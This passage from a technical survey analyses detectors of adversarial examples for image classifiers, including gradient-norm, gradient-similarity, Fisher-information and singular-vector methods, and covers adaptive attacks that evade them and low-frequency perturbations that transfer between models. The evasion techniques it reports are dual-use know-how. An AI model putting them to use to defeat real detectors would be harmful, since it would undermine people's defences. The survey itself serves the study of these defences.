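| BIM-A | 0.985 | 0.847 | 0.919 |
| BIM-B | 0.992 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.958 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ordinary mistakes on clean images | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.919 |
| Random noise | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.878 |

The last two rows show that weight gradients separate mistakes from correct answers even on unattacked images. That suits Lust and Condurache, who want to catch errors in systems such as self-driving cars, but it means an attack detector's alarm may only indicate an ordinary mistake. The attack tests used clean images that the network had classified correctly, so a deployed detector would probably raise more false alarms than these AUCs suggest.

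GraN also needs little memory and computation. On CIFAR-10 it adds 35 parameters to the network. Lust and Condurache compared it with LID, a detector that measures how an image's inner-layer activations are spaced relative to those of stored training images. LID needed about 307,000 additional numbers, mostly to store 100 images, and GraN ran in 0.5% of the time LID took. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, GraN had the higher AUC for five of the seven causes of error. Lust and Condurache didn't test GraN against an attacker who knows about it.

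### Comparing the gradient with those of known images

A gradient's direction can reveal an attack even when its size looks normal. *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) compares the weight gradient of a received image with those of training images.

Their starting point is the influence function, a statistical tool that estimates how the loss on a test image would change if a given training image had counted for more in training. Computing it requires the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, which is expensive for a neural network. Dhaliwal and Shintre leave the matrix out and take the dot product of the two gradients:

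gradient similarity = ‖g‖ × ‖h‖ × cos α

where g is the weight gradient at the received image, h is the weight gradient at the training image, and α is the angle between them. To check this shortcut, they applied the inverse matrix to the gradients of 1,000 MNIST training images. It shrank each gradient by a factor of between 99 and 107 and barely changed its direction, with a cosine of at least 0.999 between the two versions. This check involved one small network, so it may not hold for larger ones.

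For a given training image, ‖h‖ is constant, so only two features depend on the received image, the size of its gradient and the cosine. A clean image's gradient is usually almost parallel to that of at least one training image. An attacked image's gradient tends to be less closely aligned, plausibly because the image combines the label of one class with most of the content of another.

The detector computes the cosines between the received image and a fixed set of training images and feeds them to a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked examples. Dhaliwal and Shintre tested it on MNIST, two randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10 (CIFAR2), and DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. The AUC was at least 0.99 for each of six attacks on the images and four on the apps. When they trained the detector on all but one of the attacks and tested it on the remaining one, accuracy was at least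 93.75% except for BIM-B on MNIST, where it was 78%.

In *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020) also compare the received image with a known one, but they look at the effect of a gradient step. They begin to attack the received image and observe how the network's inner features move. Their term "adversarial gradient direction" refers to the direction of this movement, not of the gradient itself.

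The method uses three images:

- the received image
- a copy of it with random changes to at most three pixels
- its nearest neighbour, in the network's feature space, among clean reference images of the predicted class

The detector applies a tiny FGSM step to each of the three and records how the features change. It measures the angular similarity between each pair of changes. It repeats this for each of the network's four highest-scoring classes, at both the last feature layer and the layer of raw class scores. A random forest of 30 decision trees combines the similarities into a score.

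The three changes tend to point in similar directions for a clean image. If the image has been attacked, changing a few pixels can turn the direction considerably, and the neighbour's features move differently because the neighbour, unlike the attacked image, belongs to the predicted class. The detector did best when it used all three similarities.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two networks for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the Boundary attack and ADef, which deforms the image slightly. The method's average AUC was 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet.

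These averages come from detectors trained and tested on the same attack. When Wu and colleagues trained only on FGSM, the average AUC over the other four attacks fell from 97.6% to about 96% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.4% to about 97% on ImageNet. The weakest result was 83.7%, for Carlini-Wagner on DenseNet-121, one of the ImageNet networks.

### Gradients at a hidden layer

*AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses the "local gradient", the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to the output of one hidden layer. By default, this is the layer between the classifier's convolutional part and its final layers. The detector feeds the whole gradient, a list of 64 to 25,088 numbers depending on the classifier, to a small neural network that labels the image as benign or misclassified. It can therefore use both the size and the direction of the gradient.

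Training the detector requires no adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues add random noise to clean images until the classifier misclassifies them, assuming that these mistakes resemble those caused by attacks. For each classifier, they used only 10 to 15 clean images and 200 to 300 noisy ones. Training on FGSM examples instead made little difference, and the detection rate stayed above 97% in each case.

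Chen and colleagues tested AdvCheck with six networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Across eight attacks, it detected 92.9% to 100% of the adversarial examples and correctly passed 95% to 100% of the clean images. They report AUCs of 0.969 to 0.998 for three of the networks and seven of the attacks. AdvCheck also caught about 97% of naturally misclassified images and images altered to imitate weather conditions, so, like GraN, it detects mistakes in general.

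The settings may have made the attacks easier to detect. Chen and colleagues list ℓ∞ budgets of 0.2 for FGSM and 0.3 for the basic iterative method and PGD. On a 255-level scale, a budget of 0.3 lets each colour value change by up to about 76 levels, nearly five times the 16 levels common in transfer experiments on ImageNet. They also made the adversarial examples from correctly classified training images. Networks are often more confident on their training data than on new images, so the gradients for the clean test images may have been unusually small if those images also came from the training set.

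It is also somewhat unclear what AdvCheck measures. Chen and colleagues take the class score before softmax, the final step that converts scores to probabilities. In a standard ResNet20, however, a single linear layer follows the 64 values they used, so the derivative of a raw score with respect to those values is a set of weights that is the same for every image with the same predicted label. A detector given these weights as input could hardly reach the reported rates of 95.8% or more on that network.

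The experiments probably used the softmax probability, so the gradient would include the factor p(1 − p). This factor increases about 2,500-fold as p falls from 0.9999 to 0.55. Chen and colleagues report that local gradients of adversarial examples could be up to a thousand times larger than those of clean ones, and a change in confidence could account for much of this.

### Results against attackers who know the detector

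Finlay and colleagues were not alone in testing an adaptive attack. Three of the other papers did so, and the results vary widely.

| Detector | Data | Result under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dhaliwal and Shintre | MNIST | AUC 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Dhaliwal and Shintre | CIFAR2 | AUC 0.50 to 0.59 |
| Wu and colleagues, four classes | ImageNet | AUC 0.63 to 0.64 |
| AdvCheck | GTSRB | 90.9% to 96.4% detected |
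| AdvCheck | ImageNet | 81.6% to 94.4% detected |

For this test, Dhaliwal and Shintre replaced the logistic regression with two thresholds, one on the gradient's size and one on its highest cosine with any training image. Their attacker minimised the size and maximised the cosine with a chosen training image while keeping the input misclassified. On MNIST, the attacks needed larger perturbations, with average ℓ2 sizes of 4.1 to 11.0, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. At 11.0, the typical change is about 0.39 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be obvious to a person. On CIFAR2, the detector did little better than guessing. Dhaliwal and Shintre suggest this was because they used too few training images for comparison and CIFAR images vary too much.

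The attack on Wu and colleagues' detector used PGD to raise the loss and all the similarity scores together, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 of the pixel range. It reduced the detector's AUC to at most 0.641, from above 0.9 in the ordinary tests on ImageNet. Although the detector couldn't reliably identify these attacks, they fooled the classifier less often when it used four classes instead of one. Their success rates at two learning rates were 53.5% and 60.3% with four classes, compared with 74.9% and 70.9% with one.

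AdvCheck seems far more robust than the others, but its test was weaker. The attacker tried to keep the local gradient close to that of the clean image while raising the classifier's loss, which was weighted by λ. Chen and colleagues tried λ from 0.8 to 2 and ran only 10 iterations. On ImageNet, the detection rate fell from 94.4% at λ = 2 to 81.6% at λ = 0.8. The attack still fooled the classifier on 90% of images at λ = 0.8, so the attacker had room to lower λ further and put more weight on evasion. If the entries of the local gradient are much smaller than 1, their squared differences would also be very small compared with the loss, and the attack would have done little to evade the detector.

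### When attacked images have smaller gradients

An attack that continues after the first misclassification can move the image away from the boundary again, where the gradient may be smaller than at the clean image. Dhaliwal and Shintre found this pattern with BIM-B. The table compares each attacked image with its clean original. The middle columns give the share of attacked images whose weight gradient was larger, and the last two give the share whose highest cosine with a training image was lower.

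| Attack | Larger gradient, MNIST | Larger gradient, CIFAR2 | Lower cosine, MNIST | Lower cosine, CIFAR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 21% | 93% | 69% |
| BIM-A | 98% | 93% | 97% | 79% |
| BIM-B | 64% | 2% | 93% | 64% |
| JSMA | 99% | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 88% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 100% | 98% | 84% |

On CIFAR2, only 2% of the BIM-B images had larger gradients than their originals, so a detector that flags large gradients would rate nearly all of them less suspicious than the originals. The effect was much weaker on MNIST, where most BIM-B images still had larger gradients than their originals.

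Dhaliwal and Shintre describe BIM-B as the only exception, but in their results FGSM also reversed the signature on CIFAR2. This fits their explanation, because FGSM takes one large step without stopping at the boundary and can land well beyond it. DeepFool and BIM-A stop as soon as they cross the boundary, and nearly all of their images had larger gradients. Perturbation size doesn't explain the reversal, since JSMA's perturbations on CIFAR2 had an average ℓ2 size of 3.66, close to BIM-B's 4.42, yet 99% of JSMA's images had larger gradients.

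The results on Android apps don't fit as well. BIM-A changed an average of one feature per app, but only 44% of the attacked apps had larger gradients than the originals. This may be because the features are binary, so flipping even one can move an app well past the boundary.

In the two-class formula, the factor 1 − p approaches zero as the model's confidence increases, whether or not its prediction is correct. An adversarial example that the model misclassifies with high confidence can therefore have as small a gradient as a clean image that it classifies correctly with high confidence.

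A region can also be flat because the margin changes little as the pixels change, which makes the other factor in the formula small. BIM-B mainly reduces the first factor by raising the model's confidence. An attacker who searches for flat regions can reduce both.

Some transfer attacks search for flat regions to improve transfer, not to avoid detection. Ge and colleagues (2023) and the gradient norm penalty (GNP) attack both penalise the size of the surrogate's input gradient while raising its loss. They penalise the gradient for the true label, which in the two-class model equals p times the gradient of the margin once the attack has succeeded. When p is close to 1, the attacker can make this gradient small only by finding a place where the margin is flat. The gradient for the predicted label, which a detector would use, is then smaller too.

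This reasoning applies directly only to the surrogate. On the target, the gradient will be small if the example also lands in a flat region there or if the target is confident in its mistake. An example near the target's boundary may still have a large gradient, whether it narrowly fools the target or narrowly fails. A threshold on gradient size could therefore catch these borderline examples but miss the ones that fool the target most convincingly. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

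None of the five detector papers tested a detector on transfer examples built with a gradient-norm penalty. Four of them predate the two attacks. Finlay and colleagues' evasive attack also penalises the loss gradient, and it reduced detection to 22%. But it worked directly on the defended model, and a penalty applied to a surrogate may have a weaker effect.

GraN's results on BIM-B are the most relevant evidence that a detector can work despite the reversal. GraN detected BIM-B better than BIM-A on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 its AUC was 0.997 for BIM-B and 0.847 for BIM-A. The blur may have exposed the confident mistakes by changing the network's prediction. Or the logistic regression may have learned to flag unusually small gradients, unlike a detector that flags only large ones. Lust and Condurache trained the detector on BIM-B examples before testing it on them, so it could have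 learned this. Their AUCs don't distinguish between the two explanations, and only the first gives much reason to expect the detector to work on flat examples it hasn't been trained on.

Gradient direction is a more reliable sign of attack than gradient size in Dhaliwal and Shintre's data. Even for BIM-B on CIFAR2, 64% of the attacked images had a lower cosine than their originals, while only 2% had a larger gradient. The confidence factor in the two-class formula scales the gradient without changing its direction, so it cancels out of the cosine. A detector that uses only angles therefore avoids the main cause of the reversal, though 64% is still a weak signal if the detector relies on the highest cosine alone.

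## Jacobian singular vectors as a signature

The Jacobian's singular vectors are input directions, ranked from the one that changes the model's outputs most to those that don't change them at all. If attacks tend to use the top-ranked directions, and the rankings are similar across models, the leading singular vectors could be a sign of attack and perhaps of transfer. There is some evidence for both conditions, but it is hard to turn the singular vectors into a score that a detector can compute without knowing the perturbation.

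### The perturbation that moves the outputs most

Write J for the Jacobian of the model's raw class scores at the image x. For a small perturbation δ,

scores at x + δ ≈ scores at x + Jδ

The squared length of the change is δᵀJᵀJδ, where ᵀ marks a transpose. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the right singular vectors of J, written v₁, v₂ and so on, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values σ₁², σ₂² and so on, in descending order. Any perturbation of length ε is a mix of these vectors in amounts c₁, c₂, …, whose squares add up to ε². The squared change in the scores is then

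σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …

This sum is largest when the whole perturbation lies along v₁, so the best perturbation with ℓ2 norm at most ε is εv₁ or −εv₁, which moves the scores by εσ₁. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) notes that the approximation is exact for networks of ReLU units (which output either zero or their input) until the perturbation switches some unit on or off.

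The input gradient usually points in a different direction from v₁, but it is a weighted sum of the singular vectors. Each vector's weight is its singular value times how fast the loss changes as the scores move in the direction that vector pushes them. An ordinary gradient attack therefore leans towards the leading vectors even if the attacker never computes them.

### Power iteration

Power iteration finds v₁ without forming J:

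1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Jv, the change in the scores for a small step along v.
3. Compute Jᵀu by backpropagation and rescale it to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat until v stops changing. The length of Jv is then σ₁.

Each round multiplies the share of every singular vector by its squared singular value. If σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 1, and v starts with equal parts of both vectors, the ratio of their shares is 9 to 1 after one round and 729 to 1 after three. Convergence is slow if the top two singular values are close. With σ₂ only 2% below σ₁, the share of v₂ is still about 30% as large as that of v₁ after thirty rounds.

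Roth and colleagues show that PGD has nearly the same form. If the attack maximises the distance between the clean and altered scores instead of the classification loss, its forward and backward passes become power iteration in the limit of large steps. They report that adversarial perturbations align with the leading singular vectors, and that adversarial training shrinks the singular values.

### Transfer in terms of two models' singular vectors

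*Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines transfer using the singular vectors of both models. The paper mainly studies knowledge transfer, meaning how well a network trained on one task performs after fine-tuning on another, but the definition is useful apart from that.

Their first measure, α₁, is the change in the target's output caused by the surrogate's best perturbation, divided by the change caused by the target's own best perturbation of the same size. If all output changes count equally, expanding the definition for small perturbations gives

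α₁² = c₁² + (σ₂/σ₁)²c₂² + (σ₃/σ₁)²c₃² + …

where the singular values are the target's and cᵢ is now the cosine between the surrogate's leading vector and the target's i-th vector. Suppose the target has only two nonzero singular values, 10 and 8, and the cosines are 0.3 and 0.5. Then α₁ = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The surrogate's attack achieves half the maximum effect although the two leading vectors have a cosine of only 0.3. Comparing leading vectors alone can therefore understate transfer.

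The second measure, α₂, tracks whether the two models' outputs move in related directions as the input varies. Liang and colleagues illustrate how α₁ and α₂ differ with two functions of a number x between −1 and 1. One is x², and the other is x² for positive x and −x² for negative x. The most damaging step is the same for both functions everywhere, so α₁ = 1. But their outputs move in the same direction for positive x and in opposite directions for negative x, so α₂ = 0.

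They extend both measures to the later singular vectors. Together with the singular values, the extended measures determine how closely one model's Jacobian can match the other's after a linear adjustment of the outputs. The leading vectors have the greatest weight in this result. In an experiment on artificial data with 50 inputs and 10 outputs, α₁ and α₂ were also more informative when computed from the leading singular vector than from the second.

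On real images, Liang and colleagues used PGD instead of computing singular vectors. They used a ResNet18 trained on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, to generate attacks, then tested them on five networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | α₁ | Accuracy on STL-10 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.346 | 28.3% |
| LeNet | 0.324 | 45.7% |
| AlexNet | 0.337 | 55.1% |
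| ResNet18 | 0.538 | 76.6% |
| ResNet50 | 0.614 | 77.9% |

The two columns correlate at about 0.86, but Liang and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.51 between α₁ and the fine-tuning loss, where a perfect link would give −1. The gap is wider in their second image experiment, which used surrogates trained on different mixes of animals and vehicles. The five averages there correlate at about 0.95, but the reported figure is −0.06. On text classifiers, the reported correlation between α₁ and a measure of fine-tuning confidence is 0.27. The reported figures may come from individual inputs or runs instead of averages. If so, α₁ describes a pair of models much better than it describes any one input, which matters because a detector has to judge inputs one at a time.

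### Directions that several models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many orthogonal perturbations of the same image fool a model, and how many of those also fool a second model. Their method starts from the input gradient. If each perturbation must achieve at least a fraction *a* of the largest possible rise in loss, there can be at most 1/*a*² of them, because their squared cosines with the gradient can't add up to more than 1. Requiring a fifth of the maximum rise, for example, allows at most 25.

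They tested the method on MNIST with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 5. The table gives averages per image.

| Pair of models | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The paper's summary figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore applies to one pair of fully connected networks. For that pair, a random perturbation of length 5 in the space spanned by the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For the convolutional pair, the rates were 80% and 63%.

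These counts can exceed the number of directions in which a model is highly sensitive. A ten-class network's Jacobian has only ten rows, so it has at most ten nonzero singular values, too few for 44 sensitive directions. Each of the 44 perturbations has a component along the same gradient, and in a linear model only that component would raise the loss. Two models can therefore share a large subspace while agreeing on only one direction, provided the perturbation budget is large enough.

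Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which vulnerable models share no adversarial examples. They altered images of handwritten 3s and 7s so that the product of two central pixels indicated the digit. A quadratic model can use that product, but a linear model can't. Both models remained easy to fool, yet neither one's adversarial examples transferred to the other. On the original images, the same kinds of model had shared more than 60% of their adversarial examples.

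A single perturbation can work across many images as well as many models. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, stack the Jacobians of a hidden layer for 64 images and run a version of power iteration on the stack to find a pattern that disturbs that layer on all 64 images together. They use an ℓ∞ limit of 10 levels out of 255 and measure the change in the layer with the ℓ10 norm, so the pattern is a generalised singular vector, not the ℓ2 one derived above. Storing the stacked Jacobian for one VGG-19 layer would take about 30 terabytes, but power iteration does not require storing it.

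The table shows how many of 50,000 ImageNet validation images changed label when they added the best pattern from each network.

| Tested on | Built on VGG-16 | Built on VGG-19 | Built on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 60% | 39% |
| VGG-19 | 48% | 60% | 38% |
| ResNet50 | 41% | 47% | 44% |

The VGG-19 pattern did more damage to the other two networks than their own patterns did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of any design learn to detect edges, and that the edge-like patterns disrupt this shared step. The singular value predicted the damage poorly. In VGG-16, a layer with a value of 6,283 gave a pattern that changed 50% of the labels, while a layer with a value of 1,166 gave one that changed 52%. A later paper, *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), extends the approach to perturbations that alter few pixels.

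### From the Jacobian to the Fisher information matrix

A large change in the raw scores may not affect the prediction at all. Adding 5 to every class score leaves the probabilities exactly as they were, though the singular values of J count it as a large change. The Fisher information matrix avoids this by measuring changes in the probabilities:

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the vector of class probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p along its diagonal. The matrix in brackets maps any equal shift of all the scores to zero. For a small perturbation δ, ½δᵀGδ approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the output probabilities have changed. The leading eigenvector of G is therefore the direction in which a small perturbation of fixed ℓ2 norm changes the probabilities most, and its eigenvalue measures the model's sensitivity in that direction.

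Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, use this eigenvector as an attack. They compare it with a single step along the input gradient by finding the smallest perturbation of each kind that fools the model. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 length was 1.80 for the eigenvector and 2.11 for the gradient. The lengths were nearly equal on CIFAR-10 (1.06 and 1.11) and ImageNet (0.47 and 0.48).

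The two-class case suggests why. With two classes, G reduces to p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where p is now the probability of the predicted class and g is the gradient of the margin between the two scores. G's only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is then the direction of g. A model with many classes behaves similarly when two of them have nearly all the probability.

The eigenvectors also transfer between models. Zhao and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ℓ2 perturbations of length 2. Attacks built on LeNet fooled a VGG network 53.6% of the time, and attacks built on VGG fooled LeNet 62.0% of the time. On average, attacks from adversarially trained versions of the two networks fooled the ordinary versions 80.5% of the time, while attacks from the ordinary versions fooled the adversarially trained ones 22.5% of the time. The adversarially trained versions also used a different activation function,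 so the training may not account for the whole difference.

### Detectors based on Fisher information

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, images with larger leading eigenvalues needed smaller perturbations to be misclassified. On MNIST, adversarial examples tended to have larger leading eigenvalues than clean images, but the two distributions overlapped. Their detector therefore feeds the 20 largest eigenvalues to a random forest trained on clean, noisy and attacked images.

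With ten classes, however, G has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, because the matrix in brackets has ten rows and maps equal shifts to zero. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so at least 11 of the 20 features should be zero apart from rounding error.

The table gives AUCs for this detector and for a combination of two earlier scores, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, earlier scores | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, earlier scores |
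|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.961 | 0.824 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| One step towards a chosen class | 0.985 | 0.958 | 0.937 | 0.945 |
| Optimisation-based | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.989 |
| Leading eigenvector | 0.931 | 0.860 | 0.980 | 0.935 |

When Zhao and colleagues trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another, the AUC on MNIST ranged from 0.895 to 0.986. They don't report testing it on examples transferred from another model or against an attacker who tries to keep the eigenvalues normal.

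Such an attacker could exploit the model's confidence. In the two-class case, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the leading eigenvalue toward zero as the model becomes certain, so a threshold that flags only large eigenvalues would miss confident mistakes, just as a threshold on gradient size does. A random forest can also learn to flag unusually small values, which may be how this detector handles the basic iterative method.

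Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, use a different Fisher matrix, F, which measures how the output probabilities respond to changes in the network's weights. It has as many rows as the network has weights, so they calculate three summaries that don't require the full matrix:

- the trace, which adds up the sensitivity to every weight
- the quadratic form vᵀFv, where v is the weight gradient for the predicted label
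- the same form with v rescaled to length 1

The attack in their tests was a ten-step version of FGSM with momentum. The last three columns are AUCs.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack | Trace | Quadratic form | Rescaled form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 52.5% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Fruits-360 | 12.8% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The similar results are to be expected, because for a two-class model the trace and the rescaled form both equal p(1 − p) times the squared length of the margin's weight gradient. Confidence may also explain why detection was worst on CIFAR-10, where the attack almost always succeeded. The attack's ten steps could have moved many images far past the boundary, where p(1 − p) is small. On MNIST, about half of the attacked images were still correctly classified, and many of those were probably close to the boundary. Martin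 and Elster suggest more simply that the signal weakens as the task becomes harder.

The trace is also useful for the input version of the Fisher information matrix. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix* (G. Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds the trace to the training loss because the largest eigenvalue can't exceed it. With ten classes, the largest eigenvalue is also at least a ninth of the trace, so a detector could use the trace to bound it without computing any eigenvectors.

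### Alignment without the perturbation

All these detectors measure how sensitive the model is at the received image, but not whether the perturbation lies along a sensitive direction, as the theory predicts. Checking that requires the cosine between δ and v₁, which the detector can't compute without δ.

The detector could estimate δ from what smoothing removes, but this residue also contains natural texture. Suppose the true perturbation has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with v₁, and the texture has length 5. If the texture is at right angles to both, the residue's cosine with v₁ is about 0.10. If the texture instead has a cosine of just −0.1 with v₁, it cancels the signal. This is quite plausible, since image classifiers are sensitive to texture. The detector must also compute v₁ at the altered image, where it may differ from the vector that the attack followed.

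Another option is to compute the leading singular vectors of two models' Jacobians at the received image and compare them, which doesn't require δ. A high cosine means that a new attack starting from this image would probably transfer between the two models. The existing perturbation affects the score only by changing the point at which the detector computes the Jacobians, so a clean image could score high and an image that fooled both models could score low. The comparison would detect attacks only if they moved images to places where the models agree unusually well or badly.

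Near-ties between singular values can also hide similarity between models. If two models share the same top two directions but in opposite order, their leading vectors have a cosine of zero. Liang and colleagues' α₁ is less sensitive to this swap because it measures how strongly the second model responds to the first model's leading vector.

### What counts as high alignment

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the natural score is the absolute value of the cosine. For two random directions in n dimensions, this score averages about √(2/(πn)). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average is about 0.014, and about 95% of random pairs score below 0.035.

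The score for two models can easily exceed 0.014 on clean images. If both models are sensitive mainly to the same 100 dimensions, such as coarse patterns near the centre of the image, random directions within that space average 0.08. A detector would need to compare its score with the scores of clean images rather than with 0.014.

Measurements from one model show that real gradients can be much more strongly aligned or opposed than random directions. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares the input gradients of a CIFAR-10 classifier's negated loss and the square of one of its detector's scores, two quantities that an adaptive attacker tries to lower together. Over 1,000 clean images, the median cosine between these gradients was −0.031, and the middle half of the values ranged from −0.236 to 0.191, compared with about −0.012 to 0.012 for random directions. On successful PGD examples the median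 was −0.762, so the angle between two gradients at the received image can change markedly under attack. However, both gradients come from one defended system, and the paper uses them to study adaptive attacks, not to flag images.

### Computing cost and published detectors

One round of power iteration takes two passes through the network, one to multiply by J and one to multiply by Jᵀ. Twenty rounds on each of two models would take about 80 passes, compared with one pass to classify the image. Khrulkov and Oseledets measured about 0.06 seconds per round for one image and one VGG-19 layer on a Tesla K80 graphics card, or about 1.2 seconds for twenty rounds. With only ten classes, a detector can skip the iteration, because ten backward passes give the whole Jacobian and its singular vectors can be computed from a 10 by 10 matrix.

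The implementation matters more when there are many classes. Zhao and colleagues' version of power iteration computes a separate gradient for each class. It took 0.28 seconds on CIFAR-10 but 47.8 seconds on ImageNet. Sampling classes according to their probabilities, with about a fifth as many samples as classes, reduced the ImageNet time to 3.2 seconds. Multiplying by J, then by the matrix in brackets, then by Jᵀ would need only two passes per round for any number of classes.

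There seems to be no published detector that scores an input by how closely two models' singular vectors align, though the literature is large and one may exist. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a related idea. It modifies an image slightly and records how the outputs of several deepfake detectors change. Together, these changes showed signs of an attack even when no single detector's response was informative. But the paper then turned to one detector's internal features to look for a signal that could distinguish adversarial perturbations from other structured high-frequency content.

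## Low-frequency perturbations and transfer

Unlike singular vectors, which describe a perturbation by its effect on a model, frequency transforms describe its pattern across the image. Several papers report that perturbations made of coarse variation transfer better than those made of fine detail. This seems true of some defended ImageNet models, but it isn't a general rule.

### Splitting a perturbation into frequency bands

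The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) writes a perturbation as a sum of waves. For a perturbation δ with d rows and d columns, the coefficient of the wave with u cycles down the image and v cycles across it is

F[u, v] = Σ δ[a, b] e^(−2πi(ua + vb)/d)

where the sum runs over every pixel position (a, b) and i is the square root of −1. Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of the wave, and its angle determines where the peaks fall. Values of u or v above d/2 repeat the lower frequencies with the wave running in the opposite direction.

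The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses only cosine waves, so its coefficients are ordinary real numbers. For a row of N pixels, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, define coefficient k as

g[k] = λₖ Σ δ[n] cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N)

where n runs from 0 to N − 1, λ₀ = √(1/N), and every other λₖ = √(2/N). Coefficient 0 measures the average change in brightness, and higher coefficients measure faster variation. Transforming every row and then every column gives the DCT of a whole image.

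With this scaling, the squared coefficients add up to the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation, which is its energy. The share of energy in a frequency band is therefore

share = sum of g[k]² within the band / sum of all g[k]²

Suppose an attacker moves each of four pixels up or down by ε. The two patterns below have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms but almost opposite spectra.

| Pattern | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
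|---|---|---|---|---|
| +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε | 0% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε | 0% | 15% | 0% | 85% |

The first pattern is a pure k = 1 wave with only the sign of each value kept. Taking signs moved 15% of the wave's energy to the highest frequency. Maiya and colleagues point out that ℓ∞ attacks have this side effect because they use the sign of the gradient, so a "low-frequency" ℓ∞ perturbation usually contains some high frequencies too.

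### Low-pass masks against defended and undefended models

An attack restricted to low frequencies has fewer directions to search, which might itself affect transfer. To separate this effect from that of frequency, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, masked the perturbation's DCT so that an attack could use only the lowest, middle, highest or randomly chosen frequencies. Each mask kept the same number of components. In one setting, the low-frequency mask kept 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 components, or about 18%.

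They ran an iterative attack with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction to the next, on 1,000 ImageNet images. For untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, the ℓ∞ budget was 16/255. The undefended target was NASNet, trained normally. The defended targets were an adversarially trained network, both alone and behind each of the top four defences from a 2017 competition. These defences clean or transform the image before the network classifies it.

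The low-frequency mask beat the other three throughout. A smaller search space can't explain this, because the random mask reduced the search space just as much. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, produced the same trends as the low-frequency mask.

In untargeted attacks, low-frequency perturbations transferred much better to the defended models than unrestricted perturbations did, and the four preprocessing defences added almost no protection. Low-frequency perturbations transferred no better than unrestricted ones between undefended models. The restriction to low frequencies also did not help targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen label, transfer to defended models.

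The defended models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences mainly reduced weaknesses at higher frequencies. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also reports that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further away in high-frequency directions but leaves models more vulnerable in low-frequency ones.

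The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, even against an adversarially trained target. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Components kept | Direct attack | From an adversarially trained surrogate | From an ordinary surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
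| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Attacks from the ordinary surrogate had almost no effect on the target, which already misclassified 12.9% of clean images. For the adversarially trained surrogate, every reduction in the number of frequencies made transfer worse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small images have too narrow a range of frequencies for the restriction to help.

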